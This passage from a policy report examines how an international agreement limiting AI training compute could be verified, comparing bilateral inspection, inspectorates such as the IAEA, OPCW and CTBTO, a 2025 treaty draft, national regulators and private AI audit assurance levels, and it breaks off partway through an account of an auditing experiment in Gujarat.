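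Bilateral inspection can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the weapons. New START went almost six years without visits. Satellites could still watch missile silos, and Russia said it was keeping to the limits. An AI agreement would have much weaker substitutes for visits. A forbidden run in the illustrative state takes 90 days, so more than twenty could follow one another in a gap that long. The agreement could reduce this risk by leaving taps and sensors in place when visits stop, although a host that wants to end the arrangement can still cut the cables. It could also let the other side suspend its own limits if access is not restored within, say, 30 days.

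Inspection between two parties leaves out other states. The United States insisted that the INF talks be strictly bilateral and exclude British and French missiles. But because the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles on allied territory, five Western European countries, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had to admit inspectors. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need similar consent from countries that host American or Chinese companies' data centres, and it would not bind those countries' own developers. Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as more states join, because ten states that all inspected one another would need 90 separate sets of inspection rights.

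One side may also have more secrets to lose. If American laboratories have the better models, Chinese inspectors stand to learn more than American ones. Daley adds that a state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to join even a modest monitoring scheme. China would worry that a full chip register would list any American chips it had obtained in breach of export controls, and could expose the dealers who supplied them. The INF rule against disclosure would not prevent this, because it bound individual inspectors but allowed their government to release what they had learned. An AI agreement could bar both governments from using inspection data to enforce export controls, but the host could not confirm that the visitors' agencies had complied.

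Cryptography and equal quotas can reduce how much each visit reveals, but they do not remove this imbalance. That reduction may be enough if both governments already want the agreement. If the leading state thinks it can win the race outright, it will not admit inspectors under any procedure.

### American and Chinese views

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its AI data centres. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats that doubt as a reason to develop verification. It equally gives American officials a reason to demand access that they would be reluctant to grant in return.

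ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that some American critics doubt Beijing would engage honestly. They say China has a long record of dissembling in arms control and would use talks to complain about export controls. The piece concedes that they may be right, and notes that diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

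The Chinese side suspects that safety is a pretext. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that state media claimed in an article that Washington had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials have still spoken in favour of cooperation. Before the May 2026 summit, Ambassador Xie Feng said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", as AI Safety in China reports. His remark supports discussing safety but does not address who may enter a data centre.

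At the September talks, the two governments kept the most contentious subject, chip export controls, out of their discussion of an AI alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). An inspection agreement could not avoid the subject so easily, since its first document would be a list of chips.

American researchers have suggested smaller steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing methods for detecting dangerous abilities in models, and the Institute for Progress wants Washington to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they opened the bases of their more important long-range missiles. AI inspections could start in a similar way, at one commercial data centre in each country with no secret models on its chips.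 Each side's engineers could practise counting the other's equipment and try to cheat.

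## Inspection by an international organisation

A state that would never admit its rival's officers might still admit staff from an organisation to which both states belong. Governments have created three such inspectorates for the most destructive weapons. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions.

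### How a standing inspectorate works

A standing inspectorate employs its own inspectors and keeps them ready between inspections. Its treaty determines what they may look for and where they may go. Members declare their relevant sites and materials, and the inspectorate checks the declarations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member must also set up a national authority that deals with the OPCW and makes sure the country complies.

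The IAEA starts with a state's own report of its nuclear material. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. Analysts compare the results with outside information and decide about once a year whether the state is meeting its obligations. If they lack the evidence to decide, the agency reports that it cannot draw a conclusion, which warns the other members without accusing the state of cheating.

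Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly pursued nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared. In 1997 the agency's Board responded to this failure by approving a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material, but each state has to accept it separately.

Inspectors report to a political body, which decides what to do. The IAEA's Board has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council also reserves some seats for states with large chemical industries, and most of its decisions need a two-thirds majority. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that neither organisation can do much to punish a serious violator. They can refer the case to the UN Security Council,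 which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. Member states receive the data as well as the organisation's analysis, so a government that distrusts the staff can analyse the data itself. An AI inspectorate could share chip counts and hashes of work records in the same way, but not the secret data behind them.

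### Staff, money and time

| Organisation | Began work | Staff | Budget for 2026 | Scale of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | Shared among six major programmes | Shared among six major programmes | Over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites in 2024 |
| OPCW | 1997 | About 100 inspectors | €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification | 210 industry inspections in 2026, 241 in 2027 |
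| CTBTO | 1997, under a treaty not yet in force | Over 300 in all | $139.3 million | 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 |

The figures for field activities come from the IAEA, the chemical budget from the OPCW (2025), and the test-ban staff and budget from CTBTO's *The Organization*. The IAEA's total staff and budget would be a poor comparison because the agency also promotes nuclear power, works on safety and gives technical help to its members.

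Inspections are cheap compared with AI hardware. Dividing the OPCW's verification budget by its 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 each, which is an overestimate because the budget also pays for other checks. At that rate, visiting each of the illustrative state's 50 sites once a year would cost about €8 million. Replacing the 20,000 chips at a single average site would cost $600 million. Network taps and trusted chips for re-execution would cost far more than the inspectors' travel.

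An international inspectorate can take years or even decades to set up. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it came into force four years later. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The United States and China are among the nine. Until all nine ratify, the staff can practise on-site inspections but not carry them out. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes preparations for a full field exercise in Namibia, the first since 2014.

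Governments let the preparatory commission build monitoring stations and run them provisionally without waiting for the nuclear test-ban treaty to take effect, and the network detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO (2026). States negotiating an AI agreement could likewise have a small preparatory staff count chips and test equipment at volunteer sites for years before the agreement took effect. However, the staff would learn little at these sites about how the equipment performs against a state that wants to defeat it.

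### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and judged how technically difficult each equivalent would be, how much cooperation it would need, who would want it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A database of model releases, research, patents and hardware shipments | High: needs nobody's permission |
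| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers report incidents, compute use and results of adversarial tests | Medium: depends on developers' goodwill |
| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a body with the power to demand it |

The open-source system is inexpensive to run. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and updates the database twice a day. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the results for their assigned countries. An independent research group could build an equivalent for AI without waiting for a treaty.

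Compute accounting most needs the tool that Krawec rates lowest. Public sources and voluntary reports don't give the verifier a full count of a state's chips, and Krawec's rating is low because no body exists that could demand one. A treaty that created such a body would remove this obstacle, and a list of chips is otherwise among the simplest documents a data centre could produce. The ratings therefore help show what researchers can start today, but they are a poor guide to what negotiators should put in a treaty.

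### What members gain from a shared inspector

A shared inspectorate avoids much duplication. If the illustrative state joined an agreement with nine others and allowed each of them 18 visits a year, as the United States and Russia once allowed each other, it would host 162 visits a year. That is more than three per site, and nine foreign governments would each learn something from them. A shared inspectorate could make 45 visits, enough for a 90% chance of catching a single offending site, and give all nine governments the same findings. Harack and colleagues consider institutions most useful for complicated procedures among three or more states, but take no position on whether an AI agreement needs one.

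A host may also accept closer inspection from a trusted international inspectorate than from its rival's inspectors. This could make an agreement possible where bilateral inspection would fail, even if both used the same instruments.

Neutral findings influence states that have no inspectors of their own, but they may not restrain a government that has already made up its mind. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, but the IAEA continued to report that Iran was complying, and the other parties tried to preserve the deal. In March 2003, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American-led coalition invaded anyway, and its own searches later confirmed the agency's finding.

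### What inspectors cannot find or reach

An international inspectorate has no spies, and the largest discoveries have often come from outside it. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found Iran in violation of its obligations, which led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 deal. In 1993 the agency used satellite images from the United States to support its demand for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. In these cases an interested party supplied the tip, and the inspectors produced a finding that other governments could accept.

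The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspectors. It has a support office of three full-time staff and no procedure for verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees from 1973 to 1991, and Western governments learned its extent from defectors. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's failure on the lack of verification. An inspectorate limited to declared sites might still have missed the programme. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001, its ambassador objected that a violator could still conceal significant work in undeclared facilities.

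Syria shows how much a determined host can hide from inspectors already in the country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, then continued to use chemical weapons. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government began cooperating, and the scale of the remaining work became clearer. According to the OPCW (2026), more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Since March 2025 its staff have visited 20 of them and collected about 6,000 documents, and Syria has handed over more than 50,000 pages. The OPCW has done better where governments cooperated. In July 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last chemical weapons declared by its members.

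War can stop inspections. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States attacked three. The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2026). By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to those that had been hit (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made the normal use of safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). All field verification stopped that month, the agency's head told its Board in June (IAEA, 2026).

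By then, Iran was admitting inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspection depends more on the host state's consent than on whether the country is at peace. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted that the agency did reach a conclusion for Ukraine that year despite the war there.

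A gap of a few months in inspections would do more damage to an AI agreement, because the illustrative state could complete a forbidden run before inspectors returned. The host might also fear that an attacker could use its declarations to locate targets.

### Vetoes and budgets

The Security Council is a weak last resort for enforcing an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each veto any resolution against itself. Russia used its veto to protect Syria. Other states could still respond by suspending their own limits or imposing sanctions, and a credible finding would make it easier for them to act together. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 without the Security Council. But losing a vote in an organisation is a small penalty for a government that expects AI to give it decisive power.

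Members can weaken an inspectorate more quietly by limiting its budget. The OPCW has kept its budget for 2026 and 2027 nearly flat in nominal terms while prices rise. It has approved 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from 241 a year before the pandemic. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged the staff to make sure that the number returns to 241 in 2027. Thirty-two OPCW members have not paid all their dues. The CTBTO's members have also adopted a zero-growth budget, even though the organisation warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life.

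A frozen budget would hurt an AI inspectorate more because the number of chips grows so quickly. Members could fund it in proportion to the computing they declare, perhaps through a small annual fee per chip. At $50 a chip, the illustrative state would pay $50 million a year. Funding would then grow with the work, but states would have another reason to declare fewer chips than they have.

### Recruiting people who understand AI

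The OPCW recently advertised an inspector's post, *Inspector (P-3)*, at about $105,000 a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW contract lasts two years, and professional staff can serve no more than seven years in all, a limit that Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives away experienced people.

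Members could afford to pay inspectors more. One hundred inspectors would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, or $300 million at $3 million each. Even the higher figure is less than the $336 million it would cost to rent the illustrative state's million chips for one week at the price used earlier. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to let a technical inspector earn several times as much as the organisation's head. An inspectorate also needs only a few people who could build a leading model. Technicians can count chips and check the seals on network taps, and a small group of specialists could review unusual training records.

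Rules to protect secrets would make recruitment harder. A developer would not want an inspector who had studied its training methods to join a competitor the following month, so the organisation would have to restrict where its staff could work after they left. It might need to keep paying them while those restrictions lasted.

### The inspections that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No challenge inspection is known to have taken place since the convention came into force in 1997, although the OPCW still trains its inspectors for one.

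Requesting an inspection is risky for the accusing state. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use their right to request an inspection when the violator is backed by a great power. Governments often prefer to raise the matter less formally. When the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection.

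The right to request an inspection may discourage some violations even if no state uses it, but nobody can tell how many. The United States and China would probably be more willing to accuse each other than a small state would be to accuse either of them. An AI agreement could make requests more routine by giving each member a fixed number a year, as the missile treaties did, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

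### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Many of its experts were on loan from national governments. They supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks, and their investigation of unexplained imports of bacterial growth medium helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents.

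The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) depended on member states for intelligence, and the United States exploited this. In 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its inspectors directly.

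Employing inspectors directly makes infiltration harder but does not prevent it, because an intelligence service can recruit someone already on the staff. For AI, limiting what an inspector can take away is more reliable protection. If the instruments release only hashes and pass-or-fail results, a spy on the team has little to steal from the machines. The inspectorate's headquarters would also be a target, because it would hold every member's chip register and one intrusion could expose them all.

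Harack and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a conflict between openness and secrecy. Members have to see enough of the organisation's work to trust it, but each member given more access could leak what it learns. UNSCOM operated in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, so Iraq had little say in who inspected it. The United States and China would both insist on a say, and each might demand the right to reject individual inspectors.

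### A purpose-built inspectorate in three layers

In April 2026, about 60 arms controllers, researchers and students met for two days at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to study past treaties and what they imply for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the results to propose a new organisation for a treaty among many states. It would work with industry much as the OPCW does and rely on continuous monitoring much as the CTBTO does. International inspectorates have historically used continuous monitoring far more than rival states have when inspecting each other.

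- A global monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with measurements that operators chose to share.
- Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites when the network showed an anomaly or a member asked.
- A sufficiently serious anomaly in computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

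The automatic trigger is the best idea in the proposal, because it addresses a failure that the chemical weapons convention has never overcome. Its weakness is false alarms. If the network checked each of the illustrative state's 50 sites every day and wrongly flagged 1% of the checks, it would trigger about 180 unnecessary inspections a year. Requiring two independent signals to agree would cut that to about two, but a cheat would then need to suppress only one of the signals to avoid an inspection. The proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to later work.

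A more basic objection is that a cheating government can order utilities and companies to falsify the data on electricity and cloud computing that the monitoring network would use. Foreign stations can detect a nuclear test because the government cannot stop the shock wave from crossing its border. Chip export records are harder to falsify because other countries hold copies, but they miss domestically made chips. To work against a major power, the first layer would need instruments inside data centres, and voluntary measurements would not be enough.

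Andersson Sundén and colleagues list other differences from earlier treaties. AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present. A limit on training compute would avoid most of that judgement. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so the organisation would need to revise its methods constantly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not address whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty.

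### The 2025 treaty draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with those two countries. The agreement is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until developers know how to make it safe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and restrict research that could produce more capable models with less computation.

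States would have to place under monitoring any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Even at full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, and a smaller, unmonitored group would take longer.

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research and receiving intelligence. Its director-general could change the training limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a sensible way to deal with the pace of AI. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China. They would pay for the organisation, appoint and dismiss its head, and each hold a veto over its decisions.

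The inspectors would not be fully neutral either. A training run between the two limits could begin only after both American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments, which would still gather their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues believe that neither power would rely on anyone else's analysis. The draft is therefore largely a bilateral arrangement with an international staff, which is probably realistic for the two leading powers.

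The treaty offers much less to countries other than the United States and China. American and Chinese inspectors could examine a French company's training code, but France would have no vote on the council and could not send its own inspectors to American sites. Scher and colleagues reply that the structure reflects where power over AI lies, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members. They also suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Other governments might still see the treaty as a way for two rivals to supervise the rest of the world.

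The rule on challenge inspections is seriously flawed because the council must approve each inspection by consensus, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. Once an inspection was approved, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. The chemical weapons convention is stronger because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft could adopt the same principle by giving each of the two powers a quota of inspections that the other could not block.

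Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages. They also respond to the objection that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that an uncontrolled race could leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. Both arguments depend on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A government that thinks one is unlikely will consider the restrictions on research, which could last for decades, far out of proportion to the risk.

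The draft also permits "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build the forbidden AI. As a last resort, these could include sabotage and military strikes. The council would review each action. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly would strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to identify. They cite the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those attacks ended the IAEA's verification there, and a year later its inspectors still could not account for the enriched uranium.

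## Auditing by private firms and national regulators

Bilateral and international inspection both bring outsiders into a country's data centres. Indirect verification avoids most of that by having each state make its companies answer to a national regulator, or to private auditors whom the regulator licenses. The other states then judge whether they can rely on that system. Harack and colleagues treat the choice between direct and indirect verification as political rather than technical.

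In the illustrative state, the regulator's staff would count the chips at the 50 declared sites, check the work records, and order tests of any model approaching 10^27 operations. The state's treaty partners would receive the reports and examine how the regulator produced them.

A national regulator has powers that governments rarely give to foreign inspectors. It can seize records, question employees under oath and prosecute those who lie. A company may also let a fellow citizen with a security clearance see model weights that it would never show to an inspector from a rival state, so a government may be able to accept closer checks. These advantages matter most when a company is deceiving its own government, and matter little when the government itself is cheating or helping its companies to cheat, because the regulator works for that government.

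### How states already review each other's regulators

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, runs a well-established system of this kind. Banks check their customers, national supervisors check the banks, and experts from other countries check the supervisors in a process called mutual evaluation. The visiting experts read the country's laws and then spend some weeks interviewing officials and bankers. They rate whether the country has adopted each of the FATF's 40 recommendations and, separately, whether the system works in practice. The members debate the report and publish it.

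Rival states have accepted evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It gave both the United States, in 2016, and China, in 2019, the lowest mark for effectiveness in stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The United States passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF can put a country with serious failings on a public list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it. Its members decide by consensus, so listing a major power would be difficult. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not add it to the list of high-risk countries, despite Ukraine's request.

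The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a similar chain of checks for AI. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. This check would help with developers who rent their chips, but a company that owns its data centres would be checking itself, so the regulator would have to inspect it directly.

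To work for AI, mutual evaluation would need continuous reporting and checks on individual sites as well as a periodic review of the regulator. A country's evaluations are years apart, while a forbidden run in the illustrative state takes 90 days. The FATF also judges whether a system works well overall, so a country can earn a good mark even though some of its banks still launder money, but a compute limit fails if a single developer evades it.

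### What a foreign state would need to see

Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's Risk Group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that placing independent evaluators inside AI companies could solve the problem inside the laboratory but not between rival states, because Beijing would still not know whether an American developer had continued in secret. She wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that each side prefers to comply, which is the deterrence condition from the theory of inspection.

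In August 2026 the White House declined to publish the framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that domestic critics worry secrecy gives some companies a head start. Secrecy would also make the framework useless as evidence for China, because a foreign government can't assess a test without knowing what it requires. The United States could keep individual test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the pass mark and the consequences of failing.

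A national regulator would need legal power to enter any large data centre without the owner's consent, including those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Private audits normally cover only the company's own facilities, so even honest audits of every company would miss a forbidden training run at a military site.

Partners would also want evidence for the regulator's verdicts. The regulator could share the same chip counts and hashes as an international inspectorate would, along with the results of sampled reruns. It could also show that it had punished violators before, since a regulator that has never found a fault may be weak or dishonest. The partners would also need the right to repeat some checks themselves.

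### What exists in December 2026

The newest American arrangement relies on the companies to comply voluntarily. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent assessment and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

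On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its AI business xAI, agreed on dates. Each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force overseeing the accord, and a foreign government would hardly regard the head of the American intelligence agencies as a neutral supervisor.

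In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, Desai (2026) says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such audits, but the question is fair because a treaty partner would ask it too. Two weeks before the deal, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urging it to make audits mandatory and independent and to let the government set the standards.

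The US government also tests models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Three proposals in Congress would put a new regulator in the same department, with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

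- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

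An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included independent audits, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three proposals is law. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals come closer to what a treaty would need, because a company could not choose whether to be checked.

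European duties are firmer. EU law lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, or appoint experts to do so, and fine their developers. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must obtain independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

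California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since the start of 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. As passed, it requires them to describe any use of outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

| Arrangement | Who checks the company | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Yes |
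| EU law | The Commission or experts it appoints | No |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | Yes, by not signing |
| California law | State officials, using the company's reports | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A new federal regulator | No |

A few small organisations do much of the existing outside testing. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, had between 21 and 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues counted. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, and it publishes more about its methods than most government testers. But developers can refuse to let the institute test their models, as Anthropic did with one model in September.

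METR has shown on a small scale how states might rely on someone else's access to confidential material. It read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This told outsiders something about the redacted passages, but they had to trust METR, which is easier for American readers than it would be for the Chinese government.

China's internet regulator already reviews generative AI services before companies offer them to the public, largely to control their content. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, although a safety framework from the Shanghai AI Lab mentions third-party auditing.

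### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with researchers at many other organisations. AVERI is the non-profit that took part in Google's confidential trial. They want auditors to examine a whole company rather than a single model, because harm can come from an unreleased system or from poor security around a good one. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

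| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Parts of the model's workings, sample logs, compute records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
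| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring and compute accounting | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise visits | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 describes best practice as of early 2026. An auditor at that level accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Since the published terms of the White House accord do not name a level, a company could probably satisfy them with an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

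An AAL-3 audit could support the claim that a company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The audit depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were high.

AAL-4 is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation, which may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. At this level, auditors assume that a well-funded adversary is trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies work separately, so that an adversary would have to corrupt all of them. They inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for compute. Another team tests the verification equipment by attacking it.

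Governments would probably have to take part, to enforce the findings and to give auditors access to classified information. Audit teams might also need members from more than one country. An AAL-4 audit between rivals would therefore resemble a joint inspection, with private firms doing part of the work. It would lose some of the privacy that makes indirect verification attractive.

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible at the start of 2026 and thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. That seems optimistic, because it needs network taps, signed records and compute accounts, which nobody has yet tested against a hostile state. Their cost estimate, which they describe as very uncertain, also looks low for a treaty. An auditor would have to take apart 59 chips for a 95% chance of finding tampering in 5% of the stock, and at $30,000 a chip that alone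 would cost about $1.8 million.

Negotiators can still use the levels. A government that is offered "independent audits" can ask which level they reach, and a treaty can require a higher level for the largest developers.

### When the company pays its auditor

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A fixed fee does not remove the problem, because the auditor may hope for another contract. In AI, the auditor may also need the company's permission to see its next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to please the company.

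Financial regulators limit how much an audit firm can depend on one client, often to 10% or 15% of its fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few leading developers. If an auditor worked for all six companies in the White House accord, charged them equally and had no other clients, each would provide 17% of its income. The auditor could add smaller clients, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

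Auditors may also have personal conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and would require everyone else to disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. They also propose a body to inspect auditors' work, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

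Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. Insurers have some reason to want accurate reports because they pay for accidents. That would help little between states, since an insurer does not lose money when its own country secretly gains a military lead. A levy fits a treaty better. The $50 million a year suggested for an international inspectorate would pay for about 50 audits at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among the options because there is little evidence on how well each one works.

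### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on private auditing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and some auditors charged less for a report than the measurements would have cost.

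Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The other half continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
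- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying. The higher fee covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
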